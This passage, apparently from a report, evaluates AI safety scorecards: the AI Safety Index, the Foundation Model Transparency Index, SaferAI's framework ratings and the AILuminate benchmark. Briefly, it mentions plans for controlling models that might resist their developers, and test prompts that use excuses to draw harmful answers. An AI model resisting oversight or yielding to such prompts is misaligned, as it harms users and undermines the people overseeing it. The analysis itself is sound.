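If every reviewer had cut Anthropic's framework grade by a whole letter, its overall score would have fallen only from 2.66 to 2.49, still a C+ and the highest score. With OpenAI's score unchanged, Anthropic would have lost the lead only if its framework grade had dropped to roughly an F.

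The index's treatment of military work shows the same weakness in its design. The first edition had an indicator for military work, but the two 2025 editions dropped it. By the time the institute brought it back in July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military uses. Nobody can know whether keeping the indicator would have slowed them down, but the index did not grade them on military work for a year and a half, when many of these changes may have been happening.

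Anthropic also gave up two practices that the Future of Life Institute had praised in its July 2025 index: running the only trial with human participants on whether its model would help people make biological weapons, and not training its models on users' conversations. In August Anthropic began training on conversations by default. By December it had also stopped running the trials with human participants, at least in its latest round of tests. Reviewers lowered its grade for current harms from B- to C+, partly because of the change on privacy. Its grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B despite the missing trial, and it kept first place overall.

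This is what we would expect in a race to adequacy. Anthropic, the leader, dropped precautions that no close rival was taking, and its rank did not fall. OpenAI and Google DeepMind meanwhile gained ground until December 2025 and then levelled off. But keeping either precaution meant spending money or giving up useful data, so Anthropic had reasons to drop them regardless of its lead. The safest conclusion is that the index did not stop Anthropic from dropping them. It is still unclear whether a comfortable lead encouraged the company to do so.

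### Has the index changed what companies do?

More companies answer the institute's survey now than in 2024, when only xAI and Zhipu AI did. That year Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material that was already public, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December, and Meta in 2026. The institute publishes the replies in full, so the public now has information that it probably wouldn't have without the index.

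The trend is a little weaker than the institute suggests. Cumming calls it a "win for transparency" that five leading companies took part in December 2025 "for the first time", but OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already replied that July. The number of replies then stayed at five while the number of companies grew, so the share that replied fell from 63% to 56%. xAI answered the first three surveys, received a D- and then two Ds, and did not answer the fourth.

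The Future of Life Institute lowered a company's grade in the transparency domain by one step if it ignored the first survey. If one step means a drop such as B to B-, the penalty reduced the company's overall score by only about 0.05 points, but filling in the survey also takes little effort.

Whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report dangers and what protects them from retaliation, provide better evidence. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it had done so after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. The Future of Life Institute then advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". By December Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version, which it had released by the following July. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed parts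 of their arrangements, while xAI published nothing.

The order of events suggests that the advice had some effect on Anthropic, but new laws on advanced AI were also arriving in California, New York and Illinois, and Anthropic might have published anyway. Bad press, not a grade, had produced the example that the others were supposed to match. Publishing a policy also doesn't mean that it works. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system functions, and reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it. A company has more reason to publish a policy than to make it work, because outsiders can easily see whether one exists.

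Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, citing Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind disclosed that policy by answering the survey, so his example is largely the same evidence as the rise in survey replies.

Companies have been less responsive to more burdensome advice. In July 2025 the institute listed changes it thought companies could make with "relatively modest effort". It asked Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and asked DeepSeek to write one. A year later, neither company had done so. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the superhuman AI they hope to build. The 2026 panel still found no credible plan.

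Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks in 2025, but both had already promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit, so little of the credit belongs to the index.

Companies have mostly ignored their grades in public. None of the six commented when TIME asked them about the first edition. Google DeepMind and xAI replied to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) about the third, but neither promised a change. Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message reading "Legacy media lies".

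### Complaints about the grading

Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models is the most direct one from a company. Meta could have made the same complaint about the first edition, in which reviewers criticised it for releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model, because people could then remove the safeguards. Open weights let businesses add safeguards as well as letting criminals remove them, so the grade depends on which possibility the reviewer gives more weight. Mistral also received an F because it has no published framework, did badly on the benchmarks and did not answer the survey.

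The Future of Life Institute conceded in July 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric". The method gave credit for self-governance and published documents, which matter less in China, where the state already regulates AI. From the next edition onwards, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months and then fell back to 0.47, though the company published no framework and answered no survey in that time. The institute did credit DeepSeek's staff with speaking more openly about risk, but a swing that large probably came more from the grading than from anything DeepSeek did.

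The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The panel has only about seven people, so one unusually strict or lenient reviewer could easily reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement, issued by the institute itself, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. One indicator among 37 can't move a score far, but it does give companies a reason to call the index advocacy.

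How the press reports the grades also matters, because few customers will read a report of more than a hundred pages. For the July 2026 edition, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* put the winner first and added that no company had earned more than a C+. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) began with the low grades and then gave the order. Axios led with the broken pledges. So the absolute grade does reach readers, usually alongside the rank. The letter format probably helps, because "C+" fits into a headline more easily than a discussion of risk thresholds, and most readers know from school that it isn't a very good grade.

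### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that can improve itself, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" the coalition. In the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say that it led the effort, and count more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

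Tegmark was among those who signed. The institute he chairs has ranked Anthropic first in every edition of its index, but he also thinks that Anthropic isn't safe. The two positions are consistent, since the index had already given Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, though a customer who knew only the ranking might have been surprised by his view.

The statement mentions Anthropic's rivals only in passing, although the index gives three of them failing grades. The stated reason is that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Similarly, several companies had reversed their bans on military work, but the July 2026 reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and had lost a contract over it. Holding the leader to a higher standard prevents it from using worse companies as an excuse.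 It may also make leading less attractive, since a company with an F and no reputation for safety attracts less of this criticism.

The signatories had varied motives. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Nobel and Turing prize winners alongside Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants faster AI development. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, also signed. Some signatories would presumably oppose the stricter rules that others want, and a few may gain if Anthropic loses customers. Their motives don't make the accusation wrong, and the index's own reviewers had already documented the weakened pledges.

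Investors do not seem to have been put off. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The sale came only a day after the statement, so it is weak evidence of how customers, employees or governments will respond.

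## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scores that rose and then fell

The AI Safety Index relies so heavily on its reviewers' judgement that a changed grade may be weak evidence that the company changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, built by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, leaves much less to judgement. It scores companies on what they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. A company gets either one point or none on each of 100 indicators. The researchers have published three editions, which makes this the best repeated measurement of how AI companies respond to being scored. The newest edition on the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), dates from December 2025.

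Rishi Bommasani, who leads the project, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the first ranking showed how each company compared with its competitors, which "we hope will motivate them to improve their transparency".

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

About a third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and the rest concern how people use it. Under one indicator, a company gets a point for disclosing how much computing power it used in the final training run, whatever the amount.

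The team has gathered evidence differently for each edition. For the first, in October 2023, the researchers searched the web themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to report on all 100 indicators and let them include facts they had never published. The team then made the reports public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked for reports again, but fewer companies agreed, so the researchers wrote reports for six important developers that had not sent one.

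| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 kept, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Companies that agreed to report | Not asked | 14 of 19 | 7 of 23 |

Two researchers score every indicator separately. They agreed 85% of the time in the first two editions and 89% in the third. Each company then sees its scores and can contest them, which is worth a lot. In 2025 companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators on average and gained nearly ten points, about a quarter of the final mean. The final reports are public, so anyone can check whether a company deserved its points. (That matters because the Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM, the highest scorer, and with Google.)

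### Where the extra 21 points came from

The 2024 rise is easier to explain than the later fall because Bommasani and colleagues kept the same indicators and the same standard for each. They also recorded which points came from information that had not been public before. This new information added 14.2 points to the mean, roughly two-thirds of the rise.

Changes in which companies were scored account for about two more points, since the eight companies in both editions rose by 19 on average. The remaining five points or so come from information that companies published between the editions, or that the researchers missed the first time. The 2023 scores were probably a little low, because the researchers searched by hand and probably missed some information. When they searched for six companies' public information in 2025, they also had an AI agent search the same websites. The agent found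 relevant information that they had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, though it missed things too.

Some of the new disclosures gave little information. Scores on data labour, the people who write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. The other developers scored only 36%. OpenAI's one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough. But Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed its hardware, training time, energy use and carbon emissions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its model's first model card, a document describing what a model is and how it performs.

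### Where 17 points went

Most of the 2025 fall in the mean score comes from a change in which companies were scored. Five developers that had averaged 63 in 2024 were no longer in the index, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. These changes account for about 11 of the 17 points. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that volunteered, so xAI, which they had contacted but which did not take part, did not lower the mean. In 2025 they scored it anyway, and it got 14. Companies can still sometimes avoid a score by declining, as Microsoft did in 2025 after taking part in 2024.

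The nine companies in both editions fell by six points on average, from 55 to 49.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

Mistral's drop is large enough to account for two-thirds of that fall. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report, on a model it chose and that anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers wrote the report, on a newer model that Mistral keeps closed. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell only from 56 to 54, though IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

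In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports were written by outsiders averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from the method, because an outsider cannot find the cost of training a model if the company has never published it. The companies that didn't write their own reports also seem to be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as whether anyone can download the model, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that did.

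The new indicators make the comparison harder still. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other points became easier to earn. A company that lacks a figure because its cloud provider holds it can now earn the point by naming the provider. The researchers also supplied example answers, whose format IBM copied almost throughout. The changes probably lowered scores overall, but someone would have to rescore the 2024 reports on the new indicators to know by how much.

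However, part of the fall came from companies disclosing less, not from stricter scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, its computing use and its carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. It had also once described in some detail how it catches and bans people who break its usage rules, but the equivalent document for its newer model had little on the subject. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4 or a list of the behaviours it restricts in the model, although it had done so for Llama 2.

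### What companies will and won't disclose

All 13 companies in the 2025 edition published their terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and rules on who may use it and for what. These documents help customers and protect the company in court. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so it is hard to know whether a high test score means anything. Eight of the 13 scored zero on the basic properties of their training data, which is unsurprising because copyright holders are suing several of them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

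Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used to train their models. A year later, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) still urged the leading companies to publish this figure, which they already know and could release immediately.

Companies showed the same preference for easy or flattering disclosures in the indicators closest to safety, much as the theory of partly measured work would predict. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. The pattern was similar in 2024, when 12 of 14 developers described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and only four had evaluated deliberate misuse.

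Protection against model theft is a partial exception. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would follow certain security practices had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, some because the researchers asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but the index led some companies to disclose information that bears directly on safety.

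### The leaders fall back

Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023. In 2024 Meta gained six points and OpenAI one, while AI21 Labs gained 50 and Amazon 29. By 2025 Meta and OpenAI were the bottom two of the six. Hugging Face, another early leader, kept improving and, with its partners, topped the 2024 edition with a score of 85. But its entry that year was StarCoder, which came from an open scientific collaboration that had much less reason to keep secrets.

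Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five biggest American developers in the index, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the safety of advanced AI. The gap between their highest and lowest scores shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, while their average rose from 38 to 50 and then fell back to 38. Amazon rose from the bottom, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top, and they all ended up in the middle of the table.

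Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. The narrowing gap fits such a race to adequacy in transparency well, but there are other possible explanations. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average in a repeat measurement, particularly one with different questions, and all five companies face similar lawsuits and have similar secrets to protect. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

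IBM's score is harder to explain as the result of a race to adequacy. It finished 23 points ahead of Writer, so it could have disclosed much less and still come first, though it couldn't have known that in advance. IBM sells mainly to businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy, and some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers wanted the information. IBM may also have less to lose by disclosing. It puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, whereas the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power are the most secretive. IBM's greater openness about its electricity use is unlikely to draw many chatbot users away from a big rival.

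### A real response, or an artefact of the method?

The pattern is not entirely an artefact, because the 14 companies made 233 new disclosures in the 2024 edition, and each made at least one. The ranking may not have been what prompted these disclosures.

Bommasani and colleagues describe a precedent in facial recognition. In 2017, researchers showed that systems from three companies worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three companies had greatly reduced the disparities, while two systems that had never been publicly tested before had disparities about as large as the first three once had. This is fairly good evidence that public criticism led to the improvement. The transparency index allows a similar comparison, but the six companies scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point below the eight that had already been publicly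 ranked.

So having been ranked before gave companies almost no advantage. This doesn't rule out an effect from the ranking, because the newcomers had volunteered, could read the published criteria and had seen their competitors get poor marks. But the simplest explanation for much of the 2024 rise is that researchers asked companies 100 specific questions and helped them with the answers. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies sometimes didn't disclose information simply because lawyers, engineers and executives all had to approve its release. A direct request with a deadline gives someone a reason to get those approvals.

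The response faded as the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy. Revisions to the indicators cannot fully explain this change in behaviour, because companies had to decide whether to take part before they were scored. Most plausibly, the 2024 rise was mostly real but shallow, and the fall in the mean greatly exaggerates a real retreat by some large companies, especially Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues link the retreat to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, in which companies have more to lose by being open.

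A 2026 edition would not fully settle the matter either. The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues wrote their new data indicators to match the official template. If scores on those indicators rise, the law will probably be the main reason.

### Transparency is not safety

A company could answer all 100 questions about a dangerous model and score 100. On one indicator, a company earns the point by publishing the level of risk at which it would hold a model back, whether that level is reckless or cautious. Publishing it lets outsiders object, but that makes a difference only if someone does object and the company cares. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency "does not equate to responsibility" and that companies can game it by publishing whatever is least useful.

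A company can also get a low score despite doing good work. Anthropic has the best information-sharing grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, yet it scored 46 on the Transparency Index, compared with IBM's 95. Indicators on data, computing, cost and other inputs account for 31 of the 49 points between them. IBM got every point on those indicators, and Anthropic got three. Some of those inputs matter for safety, but many, such as water use and the pay of data workers, matter for other reasons. The two companies have the same score on the indicators about safeguards built into the model.

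## SaferAI's ratings of company safety policies

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates AI companies' safety policies themselves, whereas the Transparency Index mostly checks what companies publish. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments make their own assessments (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 criteria to each of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. The criteria are adapted from older high-risk industries and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process.

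In SaferAI's scheme, an ideal framework starts with a numerical risk limit, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million of damage. The company then works out which abilities could push a model past that limit, and how well its safeguards must perform to bring the risk back below it. If a model has those abilities and the safeguards fall short, the company stops developing it until the safeguards improve.

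The researchers scored each criterion at one of seven levels. These include 0% if a company's framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for adequate treatment with important gaps, 75% for treatment with only minor gaps, and 100% for exemplary practice.

### The best company and the best of every company

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

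| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Unmet at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 53% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 61% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 46% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 25% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% | 46% |

The median would drop to about 14% if SaferAI had also counted, as zeros, the six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had not published one.

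The peer ceiling, which combines the best company score on every criterion, is 54% overall. Other versions of the study put it at 51% or 52%. The difference seems to come mainly from an error in risk analysis, where those versions use the best single company's score, 28% or 30%, instead of the combined 39%.

The researchers calculate a ceiling by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, multiplying it by the criterion's weight and adding up the results. The ceiling differs considerably between two of the topics they scored.

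| Topic | Criterion | Weight in topic | Best score | Achieved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee oversees decisions about risk | 50% | 90% | OpenAI, Naver | 45 |
| Oversight | Another body outside the board also oversees them | 50% | 75% | Anthropic | 37.5 |
| Oversight | Ceiling | | | | 82.5 |
| Risk tolerance | Describes the acceptable risk in words | 26.7% | 75% | Meta | 20 |
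| Risk tolerance | Gives it partly in numbers | 26.7% | 10% | OpenAI, Meta, Magic | 2.7 |
| Risk tolerance | Gives it entirely in numbers | 26.7% | 0% | Nobody | 0 |
| Risk tolerance | Consults the public or regulators about it | 10% | 10% | Google DeepMind | 1 |
| Risk tolerance | Justifies departures from other industries' norms | 10% | 0% | Nobody | 0 |
| Risk tolerance | Ceiling | | | | 23.7 |

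Anthropic scores 50% on oversight and OpenAI scores 45%, and each could reach about 83% by adopting the other's arrangement as well as its own. Meta scores 22% on risk tolerance, and adopting every other company's practices would barely raise that score.

The same pattern holds across the whole study. On 26 of the 65 criteria, at least one company scored 75% or more, and 16 of those 26 concern governance. On 15 others, no company scored above 25%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would therefore have good committees and reporting lines but still lack much of what those committees need to decide whether a model is safe.

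The ceiling is 54% of exemplary practice, which is a higher standard than most people would call adequate. But it is still 21 points below the 75% a company would get for having only minor gaps on every criterion, and only 4 points above the 50% it would get for having important gaps on every criterion.

### Where nobody has a model to copy

Risk tolerance is the best-known weakness, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on it. Scores were lower still for the search for unknown risks, with nine companies at zero and the other three at 10% or less. Most frameworks list familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to commit to looking for others before release. Amazon received 10% mainly for saying that outside testers help it spot emerging capabilities early.

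OpenAI's original framework promised a continuing search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, a commitment that other companies could have copied. OpenAI removed it when it revised the framework. That lowered the best practice among the companies, so a regulator who required them only to match their best peer would now require almost nothing in this area.

All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. None scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet the plans for its capability tests. Plans for keeping control of a model that might resist its developers had a median score of 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that such a model was safe, but gave no plan for doing so.

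Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores may be low because companies haven't adopted established practices, such as the risk committees that banks and nuclear operators have long known how to run. Risk analysis scores may be low because nobody yet has good methods for estimating the risk from an advanced model. The second explanation seems right for loss of control, but it doesn't explain the zeros for non-interference, since a company can let a tester publish an unwelcome result without any new science.

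Because the criteria are fixed, a company could still gain by going first. Stating a full numerical risk tolerance would add more than four points to OpenAI's score, and it trails Anthropic by only one. SaferAI has been asking for such a number since its first ratings. No company had supplied one by October 2025, so first place on this scorecard was evidently worth less to OpenAI than the trouble of naming an acceptable chance of catastrophe. (Its lawyers might well have objected.)

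### How much weight the 54% can bear

Practices from older industries may not suit AI. A nuclear engineer can draw on decades of data about pumps and valves, whereas an AI developer has to guess at abilities that no model has yet shown. This may explain why the ceilings reach 74% for measures against the theft of models, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% for safeguards against the misuse of released models. Part of the missing 46% may therefore be work that nobody knows how to do, which would make the companies less to blame for it but would not make people any safer.

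A more serious limitation, which the Transparency Index shares, is that companies earn credit for stating a risk tolerance, however high it is. One criterion covers whether companies justify departures from other industries' norms, but it counts for less than 1% of the total. A company could therefore get a perfect score for a complete and well-organised policy that still allows a high level of risk.

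A written policy may also differ from what the company does. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. Other companies may do more than they promise. SaferAI responds that companies have little reason to keep non-sensitive plans secret. However, California's fines for breaking a published framework give them a reason to promise less.

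This affects the ceiling as well as the individual scores. On 16 of the criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers got the highest score. G42, for example, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while no other company got above 25%. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they seldom have to act on them. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, so it was partly rating its own advice.

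The scoring leaves room for judgement too. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed the results. They report little substantial disagreement but give no rate of agreement. Two versions of the paper appear to score the same frameworks, so comparing them provides a rough check. About 20 of the 780 scores differ, mostly by one level, and no company's total changes by more than about a point. In one of the larger changes, xAI's score for naming the people responsible for each risk fell from 75% to 25%.

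The same team produced both versions, so this shows that its scoring is fairly stable, but other reviewers might still disagree with its scores. A one-point lead, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI, means very little. The gap between the median of 18% and the ceiling of 54% is much too large for errors of that size to explain. If anything, the ceiling is slightly too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores where the researchers were too generous.

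### Scores that fell

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, scored six companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI zero because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. Chow quotes Campos as hoping that xAI would publish something within six months, and xAI released a draft framework in February 2025.

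SaferAI published its second round of ratings in July 2025, and that round led to the study of twelve frameworks. The table converts the first-round scores to percentages. Google DeepMind's 2024 figure is an estimate based on Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reported that the company had scored twice as high as Meta.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Twelve-company study |
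|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

Between the first two rounds, the ratings of the lowest-rated companies rose and that of Anthropic, the highest-rated, fell. This fits a race to adequacy, but a change in SaferAI's method could also explain much of it. In 2024 the researchers read everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models. In 2025 they read only the safety frameworks, so companies that publish a lot of research lost an advantage.

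Anthropic also weakened its policy. Days before it released its Claude 4 models, it removed a commitment to protect models of that class against insider threats. Campos told TIME that this was "very bad process". The higher scores for Meta and xAI reflect a real change, since both now had a framework to score, but both had promised one in Seoul before SaferAI rated any company.

Events after July 2025 are better evidence about the effect of the ratings because the criteria stayed the same. Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI worked on the larger study, and both revisions weakened commitments that SaferAI was scoring.

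xAI published its revision in August. In February it had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In August it said only that it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside tests had gone. Google DeepMind followed in September. It had previously set one threshold at a model that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version kept "substantially" and dropped the example. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to weigh its models' risks against those of competitors. Stelling and colleagues note that neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or was giving itself more room.

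Google DeepMind's total was 20% both before and after the revision. The total covers 65 criteria, so a drop on one of them barely changes it. If a company falls from 25% to 10% on describing its risk tolerance, its total falls by about a third of a percentage point. The scores for individual criteria are much more informative than the totals, but headlines rarely report them.

Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 version the policy's most significant update yet. That version dropped the promise to pause development regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion for pausing, and a zero there would lower its overall score by 1.6 points, just enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. Anthropic at least published its reasons at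 length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI published its second round of ratings in July 2025, on the same day that the Future of Life Institute published its second AI Safety Index. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D, but SaferAI scored Meta two points higher than Google DeepMind. The table ranks only the five companies that appear in all the recent scorecards.

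| Company | SaferAI, twelve-company study | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Google DeepMind and Meta each move by two places between the two scorecards, more than any other company. Most of the disagreement comes from what each scorecard counts. SaferAI reads one document per company, and Meta's is unusually clear in places. Meta scored 41% to Google DeepMind's 13% for working out how its models could lead to harm, and 22% to 4% for risk tolerance. Meta also said plainly that it would stop development if it could not reduce a model's risks enough. Google DeepMind did better on safeguards, 27% to 20%, but not by enough to make up the difference.

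Safety frameworks make up only a sixth of a company's total score in the AI Safety Index. In July 2026 its reviewers put Google DeepMind's framework one step above Meta's, but the two companies were further apart on current harms and information sharing. Meta's advantage in SaferAI's ratings comes mostly from how its framework is written, while the index gives more weight to what companies do outside their frameworks.

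Google DeepMind made a similar complaint, telling TIME that the two reports didn't take all of its safety work into account. Campos agreed that the company did some good safety research but said it made few solid commitments. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". Both accounts can be true, so readers have to decide whether research or binding commitments offer better protection. Only one point separated the two companies in the larger study, so a small change in scoring could change their order.

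The scorecards all rank Anthropic first, but not all of them reached that result independently. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers SaferAI's ratings as evidence on safety frameworks, so a generous or harsh judgement by SaferAI's few researchers can affect a company's grade on both scorecards.

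## Leaderboards that rank how safely models behave

SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index rely heavily on what companies publish about their own work. For a leaderboard, testers give every model the same requests and count how often each one does the wrong thing. The result is a rate, such as two harmful answers in a hundred, so testers could set a fixed limit. AILuminate, a test for general-purpose chatbots, produces such rates but grades models mostly by comparing them with other models.

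MLCommons, a non-profit with universities and companies on its board, developed the AILuminate test through a working group that anyone could join. Version 1.0 grades a chatbot as Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

### Twelve hazards and 12,000 hidden prompts

The test covers 12 hazards. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, invasion of privacy and intellectual property infringement. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so an assessor can leave them out.

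For most hazards, a model may discuss the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the harm. It can explain what nerve gas is, for example, but not help anyone make it. But medical, legal, financial and electoral advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and assessors don't check whether the advice is correct. An answer that recommends the wrong dose of a drug therefore passes if it adds "consult a doctor", and a company could improve its grade for advice just by adding disclaimers.

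Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts that testers send to a model. The official set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each hazard. Some imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse. None imitates an expert who keeps adapting to the model's replies. Ghosh and colleagues warn that such an expert would get harmful answers substantially more often.

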